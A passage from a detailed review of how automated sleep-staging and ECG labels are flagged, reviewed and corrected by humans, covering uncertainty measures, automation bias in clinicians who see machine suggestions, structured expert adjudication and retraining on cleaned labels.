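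Each further gain in kappa required more review. Reviewing the first 7.6% of epochs raised kappa by 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 took another 15.9%. These figures imply that U-Sleep was wrong on just under half of the first group of epochs and about a fifth of the last. Catching 90% of all errors required reviewing about half the epochs, and catching 95% required nearly 60%. The remaining errors are in epochs where the second network predicted that U-Sleep would be right.

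Bechny and colleagues compare their curve with earlier simulations. In one, on patients with sleep disorders, reaching a kappa of 0.90 required reviewing about 35% of epochs. In another, on healthy sleepers, finding 90% of the errors required reviewing half of the epochs. These studies agree on the general shape of the curve, which is reassuring, but all of them use stored labels instead of a reviewer.

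### A reviewer who always returns the reference label

The simulated physician always agrees with the reference standard, so, as with the substituted labels in San Diego, agreement can only rise. Bechny and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to measure how fast agreement rises. The curve measures how well the second network locates disagreements with a particular physician, not how well people resolve them.

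As a rough estimate from the published figures, U-Sleep's labels already matched the physician's in about 59% of the epochs that the simulation reviewed to reach a kappa of 0.90 on the first test set. A real reviewer would have to match the physician more often than that for the review to help.

| Share of reviewed epochs on which the reviewer matches the reference | Approximate kappa after review |
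|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.83 |
| 65% | 0.77 |
| 59% | 0.75 (no gain) |

Two scorers typically agree on about 80% of all epochs, but these epochs are difficult, so agreement on them is probably lower. The last row corresponds to the real technician in San Diego, whose readings left average kappa almost unchanged.

The simulation is more realistic if the reviewer is the same physician who supplied the reference. Bechny and colleagues have this use in mind when they describe review as a way to align the program's output with the "scoring taste" of the physician responsible for the patient. Even then, the physician would have to read each difficult epoch the same way twice. A kappa of 0.90 reached this way also means that the labels closely reproduce one physician's habits, which another might not share.

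### Five measures of uncertainty

Rusanen and colleagues developed aSAGA (Automatic Sleep Analysis with Grey Areas). The "grey areas" are the epochs that the program flags. They trained its neural network on 710 nights from patients with suspected sleep apnoea at a hospital in Brisbane. The program analyses each EEG and eye-movement channel separately and averages the class probabilities.

The team compared five formulas that turn these probabilities into a single measure of uncertainty. Here p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ the second highest.

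- Least confidence is (1 − p₁) × 5/4. The factor of 5/4 stretches the scale so that it runs from 0 to 1.
- Margin is 1 − (p₁ − p₂), which is close to 1 when the top two stages are nearly tied.
- Ratio is p₁ / p₂. This one runs the other way, and a value near 1 means a near-tie.
- Unalikeability is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. It is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the distribution would differ.
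- Entropy is the measure that Kang and colleagues used in San Diego, divided by its maximum of 2.32 bits.

San Diego's 1-bit rule would flag both of the epochs below, but the five measures rank them differently.

| Measure | N2 0.55, N1 0.40, W 0.05 | N2 0.70, N1 0.10, N3 0.10, W 0.05, R 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Margin | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Ratio | 1.38 | 7.00 |
| Unalikeability | 0.54 | 0.49 |
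| Entropy | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Four of the measures rank the first epoch as more uncertain, and only entropy ranks the second higher. The first is more useful to review because the program's label for it is more likely to be wrong.

Rusanen and colleagues tested the measures on the Dreem Open Data, a public collection of sleep recordings that five technologists each scored. They used the recordings of its 56 patients with sleep apnoea and took the majority label as the reference. They removed the most uncertain epochs, from 1% to 95% of the data, and recalculated agreement on the rest, rather than simulating corrections. The five measures performed almost equally well when the team removed less than 10% of the data. Between 10% and 75%, entropy did worse than the others. When the team treated 40% of epochs as grey areas, every measure except entropy captured more than 80% of the program's disagreements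 with the majority.

The Bern results support this. Entropy matched the maximum probability on the first test set, and its AUROC was about two points lower on the other two. San Diego's choice of entropy may have made the selection of epochs slightly less accurate, but the differences between the formulas are much too small to explain why the technician's review failed to raise agreement.

Programs also differ in how they use a measure to choose epochs for review. aSAGA can flag a fixed percentage of each night or every epoch above a threshold. A fixed percentage makes the workload predictable, but it wastes reviewers' time on easy nights and misses errors on hard ones. With a threshold, the number of flagged epochs varies with the night, but the choice of epochs depends on how well the program's probabilities fit the recording equipment. Rusanen and colleagues suggest letting technologists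 adjust the setting for each recording.

### Comparing grey areas with ten scorers

Rusanen and colleagues also examined whether aSAGA is unsure about the same epochs as people. They used the 50 home recordings from the Sleep Revolution project, each scored by ten technologists. For each epoch, they converted the ten votes to probabilities, so that seven votes for N2 became 0.7, and calculated unalikeability for the votes and for aSAGA's output. An epoch counted as a grey area for the technologists or for aSAGA if the corresponding value was above 0.6.

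This is a strict definition of human disagreement. If five scorers choose W and five choose N1, unalikeability is only 0.5, so the epoch is not a grey area. A grey area requires unalikeability above 0.6, which is possible only if the ten scorers choose at least three different stages and no more than five choose the same one. A split of 5, 3 and 2 qualifies, at 0.62. The rule therefore excludes many epochs that most people would call ambiguous, which helps to explain why the scorers' grey areas covered a median of only 2.4% of a night.

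The technologists could also mark an epoch as uncertain while still giving it their most likely stage. At least one of the ten did so for 3,936 epochs, about 10% of the data. aSAGA captured 61% of the scorers' grey areas among these epochs and 54% among the rest, so it also found many epochs on which the scorers disagreed but none had marked uncertainty. Flagging the same number of epochs at random would have captured only about 10% in either group.

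But aSAGA flagged about four times as many epochs as the scorers' votes did, so only about one in eight of the epochs it flagged can have been grey areas for the scorers too. Rusanen and colleagues suggest that the program's predictions were less certain because it was trained on standard recordings, while the home recordings used electrodes on the forehead.

The problem may also lie in the scorers' labels. Each of the ten scorers ran the automatic analysis built into the same scoring software and then corrected its output, so an epoch that the software mislabelled and nobody changed counts as unanimous. This shared starting point probably made the ten scorings more alike than independent ones would have been. Some of aSAGA's extra flags may be on epochs where scorers working from scratch would have disagreed.

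### Panels that scored independently

The Dreem recordings are a cleaner test because the technologists scored them independently. Even for the 25 healthy sleepers, all five technologists agreed on only about 60% of epochs. For N1, the figure was 12.09%, according to *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026).

Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025), in *SLEEPYLAND*, tried to predict which epochs these would be. They averaged the probabilities from three kinds of neural network, including U-Sleep, with versions of each trained on EEG, eye movements or both. None of the models was trained on the Dreem recordings. The team measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probabilities and by how much the individual models' probabilities differed.

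The entropy of two models' average prediction can stay the same while their disagreement changes. If both models give 0.5 to N1 and 0.5 to N2, they agree completely, and the entropy of their average is 1 bit. If one instead gives 0.9 to N1 and 0.1 to N2, and the other gives the reverse, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the models now disagree.

| Predictor of disagreement among the five scorers | AUROC, healthy sleepers | AUROC, sleep apnoea |
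|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 81.4% | 75.1% |
| Distance between models alone | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| Both | 82.3% | 82.8% |

Entropy rose most near transitions between stages, where epochs are often mixed. Distance between models also identified disputed epochs in the middle of a stage, which matters more for patients with apnoea. This comparison counted any epoch where even one of the five scorers chose a different stage as a disagreement. That definition is much looser than aSAGA's, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

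Dei Rossi and colleagues also compared the combined program with each technologist, using the panel's consensus as the reference. The program's average kappa was 0.89 for healthy sleepers and 0.85 for patients with apnoea, while the best individual technologist reached 0.83 and 0.81. A reviewer who overwrites such a program's labels could therefore move them away from a panel's consensus, even while moving them towards a single physician's scoring. It is still unknown whether this happens on the flagged epochs, because the study compared whole nights and nobody reviewed the output.

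Evidence from the scoring of arousals is similar but weaker. AJMC, a healthcare news outlet, describes a study that compared ten scorers with a program for marking these brief awakenings. Of the arousals the program missed, 89.1% had been marked by only a minority of the scorers. That fits the idea that programs fail on ambiguous cases, but arousals marked by a minority may make up a large share of all marked arousals.

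### A second reader for the hardest nights

Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues (2026), in *Fully-automated sleep staging*, did ask a person to re-read sleep recordings. They adapted U-Sleep to patients with Parkinson's disease and to people with isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder, who act out their dreams and often develop Parkinson's or a related disease later. Human scorers agree less on these patients' sleep stages because the disease alters the EEG and breaks up sleep.

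The team first examined whether U-Sleep's confidence could identify difficult nights. For each of 339 nights from two research centres, they measured confidence by averaging the program's highest probability in each epoch. Each additional 10 percentage points of confidence went with a kappa 0.11 higher. Of the information available before anyone had scored a night, only confidence predicted kappa once the team accounted for the other factors. Age, for example, no longer made a significant difference. A clinic could use confidence to decide which nights need full human scoring, although it alone explained only 40% of the variation in kappa.

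A new scorer then staged 31 of the nights without seeing U-Sleep's labels or the original scoring. The team had chosen 21 of them because kappa between U-Sleep and the original scorer was below 0.6, and the other ten from nights where it was above 0.6.

| Pair | Kappa on the 21 low-agreement nights | Kappa on the 10 other nights |
|---|---|---|
| Original scorer and U-Sleep | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Original scorer and new scorer | 0.49 | 0.64 |
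| New scorer and U-Sleep | 0.55 | 0.65 |

If the new scorer's labels had replaced U-Sleep's on the 21 nights, average agreement with the original scorer would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.49. The simulated physician in the Bern study would have raised it to 1. The comparison is imperfect because the new scorer staged whole nights instead of selected epochs, and the nights were chosen for their low agreement with the original scorer. But it shows that a human reading of difficult recordings may differ greatly from the stored one.

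For two of the nights, U-Sleep's confidence suggested that the original scoring might be unreliable. Its average confidence was 0.70 and 0.76, but its kappa with the original scorer was only 0.26 and 0.32. Its kappa with the new scorer was 0.24 and 0.23 higher. Strøm and colleagues take this to suggest that confidence can predict how much human scorers will differ. They also warn that unusually low agreement tends to rise when anyone new scores the night, because the low value was partly due to chance.

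The new scorer can't be treated as correct either. U-Sleep agreed much better with the original scorer than the two scorers agreed with each other, particularly on N3. The original scorer had labelled some of the nights used to adapt U-Sleep, so U-Sleep had probably learned that person's threshold for deep sleep.

For some purposes, uncertain epochs can be dropped instead of reviewed. Diagnosing REM sleep behaviour disorder involves measuring muscle activity in stage R, and for this a reliable sample of R matters more than having every epoch. When Strøm and colleagues kept only the R epochs with a confidence of at least 0.8, the share that matched the human label rose from 85.3% to 95.6%. This removed about a third of the R epochs, but 323 of the 339 people still had at least five minutes of R. Dropping epochs would not work for measures that depend on the whole night, such as total sleep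 time.

### Stand-ins and real trials

A language model is another possible substitute for the physician, and it at least assesses the labels itself. In *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification*, the model flagged 96.0% of the low-confidence R labels as suspicious, 51.1% of the N2 labels and 0.1% of the N3 labels. The prompt included the strength of slow brain waves, which makes N3 easy to confirm, but not the eye movements and slack muscles that partly define stage R. A technologist with the full recording might well have kept many of those R labels. Because the collection has only one human label per epoch, the researchers could not determine how many of the removed labels were wrong.

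Rusanen and colleagues call for prospective tests, in which technologists use the flags on new recordings as they come in, and for measuring the working hours saved. No such trial seems to have appeared yet. Choo and colleagues had real technologists check a program's output, but without flags. *World of ScoreCraft* studied how recommendations given during scoring affected technologists' accuracy and speed, but not which epochs to show them.

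The Sleep Revolution project may be in the best position to run one. Its 24 European partners are each due to contribute about 60 sets of three-night recordings, some 4,300 nights in all, for technologists to score on a shared system. According to *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight*, the project aims to reduce scoring time, partly by directing technologists to the grey areas.

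## Reviewers who see a suggestion

The simulated physicians in Bern always gave the reference label, whatever the program had proposed. A real reviewer's answer may depend on the program's suggestion. *World of ScoreCraft*, an experiment led from Reykjavik University and published in 2025, measured this effect in working sleep technologists.

### The ScoreCraft experiment

Sixteen technologists each scored the same hour of sleep, divided into 120 epochs. The sleeper had worn a standard laboratory setup and, at the same time, forehead electrodes that people can attach themselves at home. Each technologist scored both recordings, then scored both again a week later. In one of the two sessions for each recording, half the epochs came with a suggested sleep stage.

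The researchers marked some suggestions as human with a scientist emoji and the others as AI with a robot emoji, but all of them came from one human scorer, so the two kinds differed only in presentation. The researchers also deliberately made 20% of the suggestions wrong, copying scorers' most common mistakes.

The reference standard was the technologists' own majority vote when they scored the standard recording without suggestions. The scorer who supplied the suggestions differed from this majority on 24% of epochs even before the researchers added errors. With those errors included, 32% of the suggestions on the standard recording and 42% on the self-applied one were wrong.

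| Suggestion on the epoch | Accuracy, standard recording | Accuracy, self-applied recording |
|---|---|---|
| None (sessions without suggestions) | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| Correct | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Wrong | 82.1% | 74.2% |

Wrong suggestions did more than twice as much damage on the self-applied recording. Most of the technologists had never scored one before, and the researchers think the unfamiliar signals led them to defer to the suggestion. Flagged epochs are often difficult to score, so reviewers may defer more on those too.

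Some of the differences in the table probably come from the epochs themselves. A suggestion counted as correct if it matched the majority, and a single scorer matches the majority more often on easy epochs. Many of the wrong suggestions were that scorer's reading of a hard epoch. Even without suggestions, technologists would have done better on the easy epochs and worse on the hard ones. Comparing each person's answers to the same epoch with and without a suggestion would have separated the effect of the suggestion from the difficulty of the epoch, but the published averages cover different sets of epochs.

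Over whole sessions, suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy on the standard recording and lowered it from 81.5% to 78.3% on the self-applied one. The table's figures imply an accuracy of about 82% on self-applied epochs with suggestions. The technologists must therefore have done much worse on the other half of those sessions, where they saw none, but the researchers do not explain why.

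The researchers found no significant bias for or against suggestions marked as AI. When the suggestion was correct, accuracy on the standard recording was 93.6% with the robot and 90.4% with the scientist. On the self-applied recording, it was 86.8% with the robot and 91.0% with the scientist. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest bias. For correct suggestions on the standard recording, the confidence interval runs from about two points worse with the AI label to about four points better. The experiment also tested only the effect of the label. A real program makes mistakes no technologist would make, and reviewers may find those easier or harder to notice.

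Suggestions did not save time overall. Technologists took about 2 seconds per epoch and were 0.1 seconds slower in sessions with suggestions. On the standard recording, a correct suggestion sped them up by 0.1 seconds and a wrong one slowed them by 0.2 seconds. The researchers estimate that suggestions would cut a two-hour scoring job by 17 minutes, but they base this on the 0.3-second difference between epochs with correct and wrong suggestions. Compared with no suggestion, correct suggestions would save about a minute and a half over a night of 960 epochs.

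All these results come from one hour of one person's sleep, which the researchers chose for its clean signals and frequent changes of stage. The reference standard also slightly favours the unassisted sessions on the standard recording, because each technologist's own scoring there was one of the votes. The suggestions appeared on half the epochs, whether or not reviewers were likely to find those epochs uncertain. A program that flags uncertain epochs would put its suggestions where they are most often wrong.

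### Technicians who left most of a program's errors in place

*A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested reviewers with a real program's mistakes. Three of the four authors worked for Looxid Labs, a company in Seoul. Nine technicians scored short stretches of sleep recordings with no help, with the program's sleep stages, or with those stages plus visual explanations, such as boxes around the wave patterns that had led the program to its answer.

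The program and its explanations raised the technicians' average F1 from 0.43 to 0.68. Both figures are low because the technicians saw some of the test epochs alone, without the rest of the night's recording. Cohen's kappa between technicians rose from 0.35 to 0.77.

The program was wrong on 121 of the 392 test epochs, partly because the researchers had deliberately included epochs that it got wrong. The technicians changed only about 28% of these wrong labels, with or without the explanations. This percentage is approximate because it does not match the counts printed beside it. When the technicians did change a wrong label, they did not always choose the right one.

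Kappa measures how often the technicians agree with one another, so it also rises when they leave the same wrong label in place. Some of the increase came from labels that the program got right, and some must have come from errors that they all accepted.

Explanations made the program more convincing. One technician described going back to the recording after disagreeing with the program, to check whether there was good enough reason to change the label. Checking again can prevent a hasty correction, but it can also lead a technician to keep a wrong label.

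### Wrong computer readings of ECGs

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, had 30 hospital residents read 23 ECGs with or without the computer's printed diagnoses. Wrong diagnoses significantly influenced the residents' readings.

The largest of the later experiments took place at the University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, recruited 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties. Each read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals. One round gave no proposed diagnosis, one gave a single proposal that was wrong in exactly half the cases, and one gave four proposals, of which one was right.

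When the single proposal was correct, the cardiology fellows agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the others 87.5%. When it was wrong, the cardiology fellows agreed with it 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%. The difference between the groups on wrong proposals was not statistically significant.

*Automation bias in medicine* (2018), which seems to analyse the same 9,000 readings, reports that a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the other readers. Readers' confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right, which could be a problem for a review team that sends only its least confident readings to a second expert.

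A suggestion can also affect a decision without changing the label. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read a brief description of a patient and interpreted one ECG. Some copies carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false reading did not significantly change the residents' interpretations, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who did not. Comparing only labels would have missed this effect, although a single ECG is a narrow test.

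Physicians also miss wrong computer readings in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region whose ECG machine had reported one of these rhythms. The report was false for 89 patients, and physicians left 36 of the false reports (40%) uncorrected. Twelve patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but increase the risk of bleeding. The fellows in Brno accepted wrong proposals at a similar rate, although the physicians in Sweden were treating real patients.

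Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment used images rather than signals, and the researchers designed the run of correct suggestions to build trust, but review software that is usually right would build trust in much the same way.

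### Why the rate of changes is hard to interpret

Hospitals rarely run such experiments, but many keep both the machine's first report and the version the physician signed. Chiu and colleagues used 159,630 ECGs in Los Angeles to measure the share of reports that physicians alter, but that share does not show how many errors physicians miss. In the two invented hospitals below, physicians alter 18 of every 100 reports.

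| Per 100 reports | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine readings | 20 | 40 |
| Errors that physicians correct | 16 | 16 |
| Correct readings that physicians reword | 2 | 2 |
| Reports altered | 18 | 18 |
| Errors left in the signed reports | 4 | 24 |

The hospitals' records of alterations would look the same, although physicians in hospital A catch 80% of the errors and those in hospital B only 40%. To tell the hospitals apart, someone would have to re-read a random sample of cases, including those with unaltered reports, without seeing either version of the report. Even then, the low catch rate in hospital B would not prove anchoring, because physicians might miss the same errors when reading from scratch. To show that the machine's report caused the misses, the comparison would need to include readers who never saw it.

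Better software is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the fall in the Los Angeles rate between 2011 and 2023. Version 22 of the software produced most of the sampled readings in both 2015–16 (88%) and 2019–20 (65%), yet the share of reports that physicians altered fell from 47.6% to 21.7%.

A change in who was reading could have contributed, as well as growing trust in the machine. Half the sample came from eight physicians, and Chiu and colleagues could not account for staff turnover. Physicians also differ in what they change. The eight deleted 76.0% of the machine's statements about pacemakers, while the others deleted 51.3%. The team also left out physicians who changed almost every report they read, which affects the rate.

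The same caution applies to any review of a model's labels, including the Singapore technologists' changes to a sleep-staging program's output.

### How a model's error becomes a confirmed label

Anchoring in a label review can introduce new errors and make existing ones look verified. Suppose a program suggests N2 for an epoch that is really N1, and the reviewer agrees after a quick look. The archive now contains a wrong label that an expert has checked, so later users have more reason to trust it. If the epoch was previously labeled N1, the review has also replaced a correct label with an error.

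The reviewers of PTB-XL's rhythm labels could see the model's suggestion and rejected it in 44 of 200 cases. If they had accepted wrong suggestions as often as the cardiology fellows in Brno did, about 20 of the 156 suggestions they accepted would also be wrong. They were experienced readers working in a pair, so the real number is probably lower, but it can't be determined from the review.

Adding more reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. Like the Challenge programs that learned from the same faulty labels, reviewers who start from the same suggestion tend to share its mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each check a wrong label, and each has a 70% chance of leaving it in place, roughly the rate among Hwang's technicians. Even if they decide independently, at least two of them will keep it in 78% of cases:

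3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.78

The vote would therefore leave more errors in place than one reviewer working alone. Voting reduces errors only if each reviewer keeps a wrong label less than half the time. If the same three people read these epochs blind and each was wrong 30% of the time, the majority would be wrong in at most 22% of cases. So when reviewers correct the same output, as in the ten scorings used to test aSAGA, high agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

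### The case for showing suggestions

Blinding reviewers to a good program's suggestions can make them slower and less accurate, because most of those suggestions are right. The technologists in the Reykjavik experiment were more accurate with correct suggestions, and the fellows in Brno did better overall with a single proposal than with none, even though half the proposals were wrong. In Singapore, checking a program's output took less than half as long as scoring from scratch.

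Reviewers can also learn where a program is weak, but only if they see its output. One of Hwang's technicians noticed that the program mistook the slow drift caused by sweat for the slow waves of deep sleep (N3), and so began checking its N3 labels more closely.

ScoreCraft's averages give a rough idea of when suggestions are worth showing. On the standard recording, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by 5.4 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.3, so suggestions help on balance if more than 38% of them are right. On the self-applied recording, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by 6.5 points and a wrong one lowered it by 7.3, which raises the threshold to 53%.

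A good sleep-staging program is right on about 80% of all epochs, far above either threshold. It does worse on the epochs it flags; in the Bern simulation, about 59% of these already matched the physician's label. At that rate, suggestions would give a net gain of about one to two points, based on the ScoreCraft averages. Suggestions help most on easy epochs, which a selective review leaves out.

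Even a small gain may be worthwhile for a clinic with a patient waiting for a report, if the work is also faster. But an archive's corrected labels will serve as evidence of what experts think, and a reading influenced by the program is weaker evidence.

### Blinded reading and reading first

The simplest remedy is to hide both the stored label and the model's output, as the organisers of the 2017 Challenge did. The suggestion then can't sway reviewers directly, but they may still know that every record they receive was flagged. Mixing in unflagged records would hide which ones were flagged and provide an audit sample, but it would require extra readings.

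A compromise is to show reviewers the suggestion only after they have read the signal themselves. Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*, describe a program for ECGs that builds on the reader's own step-by-step interpretation. In a label review, the software could save the first reading before revealing the model's label, so that the team could measure how often the suggestion corrected a reading or introduced an error.

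Rating a case before seeing the model's suggestion does not stop reviewers from deferring to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a rating, they said it was sometimes because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A team that uses this method therefore has to decide in advance whether the first or the second reading counts as the label, and should ideally keep both.

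The extra work is modest if only flagged records go through both steps. The evidence is limited, though, because none of these experiments compared reading the record first with seeing the suggestion from the start.

### Showing several candidates

In their last round, Novotny and colleagues instead had the fellows choose from four proposed diagnoses. After adjusting for experience and other factors, the odds of a correct reading were 4.4 times as high with four proposals as with none, and 10.9 times as high with a single correct proposal. Confidence also tracked accuracy somewhat better with four proposals. The researchers think that having several answers to choose from made the fellows weigh the evidence more deliberately, and they recommend that ECG machines print several diagnoses.

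The experiment favoured the method with four proposals in two ways. The right answer was always among the four, which made the task easier than an open question and meant that a fellow guessing at random would have been right a quarter of the time. This round also always came last, after the fellows had read each ECG twice. They had received no feedback, but practice may have helped.

A reviewer could be shown the stored label and the model's label in random order, without being told which is which, so that they have no source to defer to. They would also need a "neither" option, because both labels can be wrong, as they were for four of the 164 PTB-XL records in the rhythm audit that had a stored rhythm label. This format takes almost no extra effort, but it still steers attention towards two answers, and no study here has tested it on flagged records.

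### Structured discussion

Blinded readers who disagree can discuss the case. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists in Toronto score 1,920 epochs independently. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the epochs, then met to discuss 30 of those. They could declare an epoch impossible to resolve, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30.

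The group's decisions often differed from a simple majority vote, with a kappa of only 0.54. The discussion may have brought out evidence the majority had missed, or one person's opinion may have carried extra weight. One technologist's original labels had a kappa of 0.63 with the group's decisions, while another's had a kappa of 0.02, no better than chance.

Some people did seem to have more influence in the sessions. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, recorded 106 minutes of face-to-face discussion among three technologists. They noticed that the group favoured its most dominant members and those who seemed most expert, and that the same happened over video. A colleague's opinion can anchor a reader in the same way as a program's suggestion.

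The team therefore moved the process online. It recruited 36 sleep professionals, divided them into panels of three and gave each panel one full night to score. The members first scored the night independently, then took turns reviewing every epoch on which they had disagreed. They could see each other's labels and reasons, but not names or qualifications. For each decision they had to cite at least one scoring rule and state how far the recording met its conditions.

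The panels disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 epochs (44%). After each member had taken one turn, 1,667 of these (37%) were still unresolved. The contrast with the unanimous decisions in Toronto suggests that some face-to-face consensus comes from social influence, although the epochs and experts were different. The online format also gave the first reviewer no chance to respond to the last, so another round might have settled more cases.

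An unresolved epoch is useful to an archive because it is probably ambiguous and comes with written reasons for each reading. Those reasons can show whether the experts saw different things in the signal or applied a rule differently. Some disagreements were easier to resolve. In the earlier face-to-face sessions, technologists sometimes agreed as soon as they displayed the signal at the same scale, and settling one epoch sometimes settled the next few.

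Such thorough discussion is expensive. The researchers paid each participant $112.50 for an estimated three hours of work. One night therefore cost about $338 and took about nine expert hours, several times what a single technologist needs. Discussion suits a small test set, or the few flagged records on which blinded readers have already disagreed, better than a whole archive.

### An assistant that points out ambiguity

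*Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis* (Schaekermann, 2020) used the records of these discussions to develop another remedy. It compared two assistants that suggested labels for medical recordings and showed how uncertain each suggestion was. The ambiguity-aware version also highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for the competing labels.

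Experts who used the ambiguity-aware assistant reviewed a significantly larger share of the contentious cases. In some cases experts had chosen the arguments from the scoring guidelines, and in others the researchers had drawn them at random. The relevance of the arguments affected how accurately reviewers revised the assistant's labels. Arguments are also suggestions, and a plausible but irrelevant one can mislead a reviewer.

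*Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, Schaekermann's thesis from the same research programme, reports that ten medical generalists diagnosed difficult cases significantly more accurately after reading specialists' discussions of them. This supports the idea that seeing the reasons on both sides helps a reader more than seeing one answer.

The ambiguity-aware assistant was a simulation, however. It marked cases as contentious because real experts had already disagreed about them, and a program working on a new recording would not have that information. A working version would have to predict the disagreement itself. Most of aSAGA's flags fell outside the epochs that its scorers disputed most, which suggests that this is hard to do. Reviewers who relied on such warnings would spend much of their time on epochs that experts found clear, and would get no warning about many that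 experts found unclear.

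## Retraining on cleaned labels: what the model gains

Many teams clean labels to train a better model. The studies that measure the benefit differ mainly in the source of the corrections, which may be cardiologists, a handful of expert labels, the model itself or a language model. Correcting errors that researchers added on purpose helps a great deal, but the gains from correcting errors already in the archives are mostly small or hard to separate from the effects of flaws in the test labels.

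### Training on cardiologists' over-reads

Much public ECG data has only machine labels. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), for example, uses 799,981 ECGs from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers labelled them by searching the ECG machine's written reports for set phrases. A network trained on such labels learns to imitate the ECG machine, including its mistakes.

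In *Beyond Machine Interpretation*, Kwak, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared machine labels with cardiologists' labels (over-reads) on more than two million ECGs that had both. They trained models directly on the labels, by self-training and by contrastive learning. In self-training, a model first learns from the over-reads, then labels public ECGs, which are added to the training data. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match each ECG with its written report. With all three methods, models trained on over-reads did better than models trained on machine readings, especially for rare but clinically important conditions.

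Rare conditions have the most to gain because a few errors can swamp a small class, as happened to flutter in PTB-XL.

The study's abstract gives neither the size of the gain nor the source of the test labels. If the test labels are over-reads from the same hospital, models trained on over-reads have an advantage, because they have also learned those cardiologists' habits. However, *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) notes that the Beth Israel cardiologists may refer to the machine's report or ignore it. Any machine error that a cardiologist leaves in place appears in both the machine labels and the over-reads, which makes the two training sets more alike and the measured gain smaller.

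### A hundred expert labels

Few teams have two million over-reads. *Learning under Label Noise through Few-Shot Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Saeed, Spathis and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a three-step method can improve a network using only 100 expert labels.

1. **Train on all the labels, but trust them less.** The team softens every label, right or wrong. With five sleep stages, a label of N2 becomes 0.96 for N2 and 0.01 for each of the others. The program also keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training, which dampens the effect of individual bad labels.
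2. **Fine-tune on expert labels.** An expert labels 100 examples spread across the classes, and the network trains further on these alone.
3. **Average the two networks.** Each parameter of the final network is a weighted average of its values before and after fine-tuning. The team gave the earlier network a weight of 0.15 when the labels were very unreliable and 0.9 when they were fairly clean, so a user needs some idea of how bad the labels are.

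Saeed and colleagues simulated the expert review in their experiments. They treated the labels that came with each dataset as the truth, replaced some with wrong ones, and took the 100 "expert" labels from the originals. They tested the method on sleep stages from one EEG channel, on four heart rhythms in twelve-lead ECGs from Ningbo, China, and on five kinds of artefact in hospital EEGs, such as traces of eye movements. A fourth task used motion sensors in phones.

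| Task | Training | No added errors | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | Ordinary | 79.7% | 78.9% | 61.3% | 30.0% |
| | With refinement | 80.6% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 74.1% |
| Heart rhythms | Ordinary | 92.9% | 91.0% | 75.2% | 25.5% |
| | With refinement | 94.7% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 83.0% |
| EEG artefacts | Ordinary | 84.4% | 76.9% | 65.2% | 29.3% |
| | With refinement | 86.2% | 81.5% | 77.5% | 72.6% |

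Retraining on the cleaned labels gains 12 to 16 points when 40% of the labels are wrong, but only one or two points when the team added no errors. Without added errors, the "expert" labels were the same as the ones the network already had, so the small gain must come from the training technique.

Ordinary training on sleep stages lost less than a percentage point when a fifth of the labels were wrong. Scattered errors do little harm as long as the right label remains the most common one for each kind of signal. If only about 2% of PTB-XL's rhythm labels are wrong, correcting them may barely change a model's overall accuracy. Errors concentrated between particular pairs of classes do more harm. When Saeed and colleagues mislabelled 40% of the examples this way, ordinary training reached only 52.4% on sleep stages and 59.5% on heart rhythms, compared with 77.6% and 90.9% with refinement.

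Most of the benefit came from the clean labels. On the artefact task with 40% of the labels wrong, training on softened labels alone gave 63.8%, and the running average raised this to 68.0%. Fine-tuning on the 100 clean labels raised it to 76.9%. Averaging the two networks added 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

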